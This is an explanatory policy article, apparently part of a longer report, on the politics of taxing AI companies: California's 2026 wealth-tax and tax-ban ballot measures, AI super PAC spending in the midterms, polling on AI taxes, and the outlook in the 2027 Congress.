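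The danger looked modest in the official estimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* put the revenue at tens of billions of dollars and the possible loss of income tax at less than $1 billion a year. If the tax had raised $50 billion and then cost the state $1 billion every year, the losses would have taken 50 years to cancel the gain, ignoring interest.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028, opposed the tax from the beginning and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. The union offered to scale it back, but the measure went to the voters. Newsom said a state wealth tax would put California at a disadvantage and that he preferred a national minimum tax. The state Democratic Party still narrowly endorsed the measure, according to CalMatters (2026), which called the tax popular in August. Sanders campaigned for it across the state. But Planned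 Parenthood and the California Teachers Association, which usually side with Democrats, joined Newsom in arguing that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems.

On 3 November the tax lost by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. In the Associated Press's voter poll, most people under 30 voted for it and about seven in ten people aged 65 and over voted against it.

Opponents had also put a rival measure on the ballot. Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on owning financial assets or other personal property, according to *Proposition 42* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office. It also limits retroactive taxes. If voters had passed both measures, the one with more votes would generally have prevailed.

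Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires put $159 million into Proposition 42. Its campaign, backed by firefighters' and police unions, told voters the measure would protect pensions and retirement accounts. Proposition 40's tax would have spared most of these, so the campaign was warning about taxes nobody had yet proposed. Australia's miners made a similar appeal when they called the RSPT a "hand grenade" for retirement savings. The age gap in the vote suggests that such warnings work, although older voters might have opposed the tax anyway.

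Newsom endorsed Proposition 42, which led by only 2.6 points with about 96 per cent of votes counted when the Associated Press called the result on 13 November, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. The ban now prevents them from trying a better-written version. The union plans to try again in 2028, but would probably also have to persuade voters to lift the ban.

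According to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*, the ban covers investments, intellectual property and business interests but leaves existing income taxes in place. California could still tax an AI company's profits, including its rent, but could no longer tax founders for owning shares. Courts would have to decide whether a state version of Sanders's levy, which the company would pay in new shares, is a tax on ownership. The limit on retroactive taxes would also make it harder for California to wait until a model succeeded and then tax the profits already made. These restrictions do not bind Congress.

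Californians did not reject every tax on the rich. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reported that they approved a tax on high incomes.

| Measure | What it proposed | Main reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | One-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth | $378 million against | Failed, 47.2% in favour |
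| Proposition 42 | Ban on new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property | $159 million from billionaires in favour | Passed, about 51% in favour |
| Proposition 3 | Make a temporary tax on high incomes permanent | Nearly $60 million in favour, from the teachers' union | Passed |

The spending figures for the first two measures may overlap, because the same committee campaigned on both.

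Voters first approved the high-income tax in 2012, and it would have expired in 2031. It applies to individuals who earn more than $371,000 a year and has raised between $5 billion and $15 billion a year, up to 15 per cent of California schools' revenue (Jones 2026, *Billions on the line for schools as voters decide Prop. 3*). The teachers' union that opposed the billionaire tax paid for the campaign to keep this one. Like Queensland's coal royalty and Norway's petroleum tax, the high-income tax already paid for something people would miss.

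Proposition 40 might have failed even without the $378 million in campaign spending, because the governor's opposition and the fear of losing income tax revenue could each have moved the 2.8 per cent of voters whose switch would have reversed the result. The money did ensure that voters heard those arguments.

### How far California is a guide

Unlike a rent tax on AI companies, a tax on billionaires' wealth falls on everything they own, whether it came from rent, a normal return or an inheritance. The economists' argument that a rent tax does not discourage investment therefore does not apply to it. About 200 people would have paid the wealth tax personally, which gave each of them a strong reason to contribute to the campaign. Managers of an AI company fighting a rent tax would instead be spending shareholders' money to protect shareholders' profits.

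Moving is also easier within one country. A billionaire can escape a California tax by moving to another state, but American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and a company incorporated in the United States remains American for tax purposes. The most effective argument against Proposition 40 would therefore be weaker against a federal tax. Even while fighting the state measure, Newsom wrote that the US government should own a stake in AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

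In other respects California was a favourable place for a tax on the rich. It is a Democratic state, very few residents would have paid, and the money was for health care. A federal tax on AI would need votes from places without those advantages. Voters also had to accept or reject Proposition 40 as written, so its opponents had to defeat it outright. Members of Congress can amend a bill, so opponents of a federal tax could settle for a lower rate or a narrower base, which is what the industry won in most of the resource tax contests.

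### The money spent on Congress

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, but with much less success. They spent through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The larger of the two networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

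Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against Alex Bores, a Democratic primary candidate in a New York district who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives slightly higher figures of more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores finished second despite Public First's larger spending, but Leading the Future did not get a winner who shared its views, because Micah Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

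After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest general election bet was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a tally Stan cites. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

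These defeats are weak evidence about a fight over tax. Democrats did very well across the country, so most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever funded them. The networks were also arguing about regulation, not tax. And money spent on safe seats can still help donors later, because members who win easily remember who helped them. But the results do show that AI companies cannot make a whole party nervous by advertising, the way Australia's miners did. The miners' advertisements were about jobs and savings, while candidates in 2026 could attack opponents for their ties to AI.

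The $79 million was also only about a fifth of what opponents spent on Proposition 40. If Congress came close to passing a large AI tax, the industry would probably spend far more than it did in 2026.

### Voters who see their own interest

Polls suggest a tax on AI would start with majority support. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey for the group Project 270 in which 64 per cent of registered voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a left-wing campaign group, 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers.

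Neither result measures support for a rent tax. The first combines AI developers with companies such as Amazon that people may want to tax for other reasons. The second concerns employers that use AI, so a supermarket chain that laid off cashiers would pay, while an AI company that kept hiring might owe nothing. Groups that want to show support for a policy also have an incentive to word poll questions favorably. Early support can shrink during a campaign, as it did for Proposition 40.

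Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The places that held these votes were probably those where opposition was already strong, and voting against a data centre doesn't show support for a profit tax. But the results suggest that the AI industry would gain less than the miners did by threatening to invest elsewhere. When Fortescue put its mines on hold in 2010, Australians could see jobs disappearing. If an AI company threatened to cancel a data centre, many towns would be relieved.

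State governments have been keener to attract data centres, and Ramzanali describes them competing with exemptions from sales and property taxes. So the threat to build elsewhere may still work on a governor or a legislature, and it may also work on members of Congress from districts that depend on construction.

The AI industry can't promise jobs as credibly as the miners could, because its own leaders have warned that AI could replace workers. Altman told a conference in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). If he is right, the industry will be less frightening, and politicians will have less need for a tax to compensate the unemployed.

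The industry's best argument may become that a tax would hurt people's savings. Many Americans own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google through retirement accounts, and more will own shares in AI developers as those companies go public. Any tax on existing AI rent would lower the value of those accounts a little, so the industry could make the argument that worked for Proposition 42, with better grounds. Anthropic's proposal to let savers hold stakes in AI companies would increase the number of voters with something to lose from a later tax. A public wealth fund would have the same effect.

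### The China argument

Australia's miners could say that a tax would drive investment to mines in other countries. Australia would then have lost money and jobs, but nobody claimed that its security was at stake, and China was mainly a customer for the ore. AI companies can say that a tax would hand a strategic technology to a rival power. The industry already uses this argument against state regulation, claiming that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

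Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", and that he would rather have the decisions made in America than in China. His argument combines two dangers. American companies might build in other countries to avoid the tax, which would be a loss but would not put their models in Chinese hands, or they might build less and fall behind Chinese rivals.

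Whether AI companies would build less depends on the tax. Rounds is right about most of the taxes now before Congress, which could stop companies from building financially risky models. A Brown tax would not stop them, as long as they trusted the government to pay its share of their losses.

The difficulty is political, because a senator answering the China argument would have to defend refunds worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and its competitors, which would be very unpopular. Dropping the refunds would make the bill more popular but leave the senator without a good answer to Rounds. Some Republicans are less worried. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a persistent critic of AI companies, told Roll Call that the push to tax them was "not bad".

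### The "good version"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that AI could create inequality so extreme that it would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". According to Roll Call, he also made a practical argument to billionaires that if they did not support a good version of such a policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

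The argument is sound if the alternative really is a bad tax. Someone who expects Congress to take half of an AI company's shares should prefer almost any rent tax. But the threat of a bad tax persuades people only while they think it might pass, and the results in California suggest that opponents can defeat one. Billionaires there opposed a tax they considered bad, won, and got a ban on wealth taxes without having to accept a good tax.

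Companies can sincerely support sharing AI's gains and still oppose every bill that would do it, because the details determine what they pay. Altman has offered the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, while Sanders would take 50 per cent. For a company worth $1 trillion, the difference is $450 billion, enough to make a supporter of the first plan spend heavily against the second. A company also pays nothing for supporting the idea before a bill exists, and its support can earn it a place in the negotiations. Once a company goes public, its managers also have to explain to shareholders why they gave up more than they had to.

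Newsom has followed the same pattern as the companies. He supports higher taxes on the rich in general, but he opposed the one on his state's ballot and endorsed a ban that also covers better taxes.

The large miners' bargain in 2010 is the clearest example of a company's "good version" of a tax, because the market-value deduction removed most of the tax they had agreed to. An AI company could similarly endorse a 40 per cent tax on AI rent on condition that it could deduct the market value of its existing models and brand. It would look generous but pay very little. Its position on the starting base, meaning the value of existing assets it could deduct, would therefore be better evidence of how much tax it was willing to pay than its position on the rate.

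AI companies would also want different versions of the tax. Google could live with a tax that gave no refunds, and might even welcome one that held back newer rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have large losses behind them, would want refunds and a generous allowance for past losses. Nvidia would prefer a tax that stopped at the companies that train models. These differences are sharper than the ones among Australia's miners, and the industry already funds two rival political networks. (Anthropic has barred the nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its donation on elections, though Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.)

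Division within an industry does not always help a government, as Gillard's deal with the largest miners showed. A government could negotiate first with the AI companies that are still losing money and offer them refunds in exchange for publicly supporting the tax.

### The Congress of 2027

Rudd's government had to hold an election within months of announcing the RSPT, so every week of the miners' advertising threatened it. American election dates are fixed, and the next federal election is in November 2028. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. The new majority will therefore have a chance to tax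 AI but no clear mandate from voters to do so.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, but a tax bill can pass with a simple majority through a budget procedure called reconciliation. Republicans used it in 2025 to pass the law that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately.

The bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump signed those deductions into law and broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on American technology companies, so he is unlikely to approve a new tax on them. He may be more open to public shareholding, since his government took a stake in Intel in 2025, although it paid for those shares.

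The president's term ends in January 2029. Unless he changes his mind or accepts a tax as part of a larger bargain, a rent tax on AI cannot become law before then. Opponents of the RSPT had 53 days before Rudd fell, and opponents of Proposition 40 had about a year. Opponents of a federal AI tax would have two years to campaign against it before it raised any revenue.
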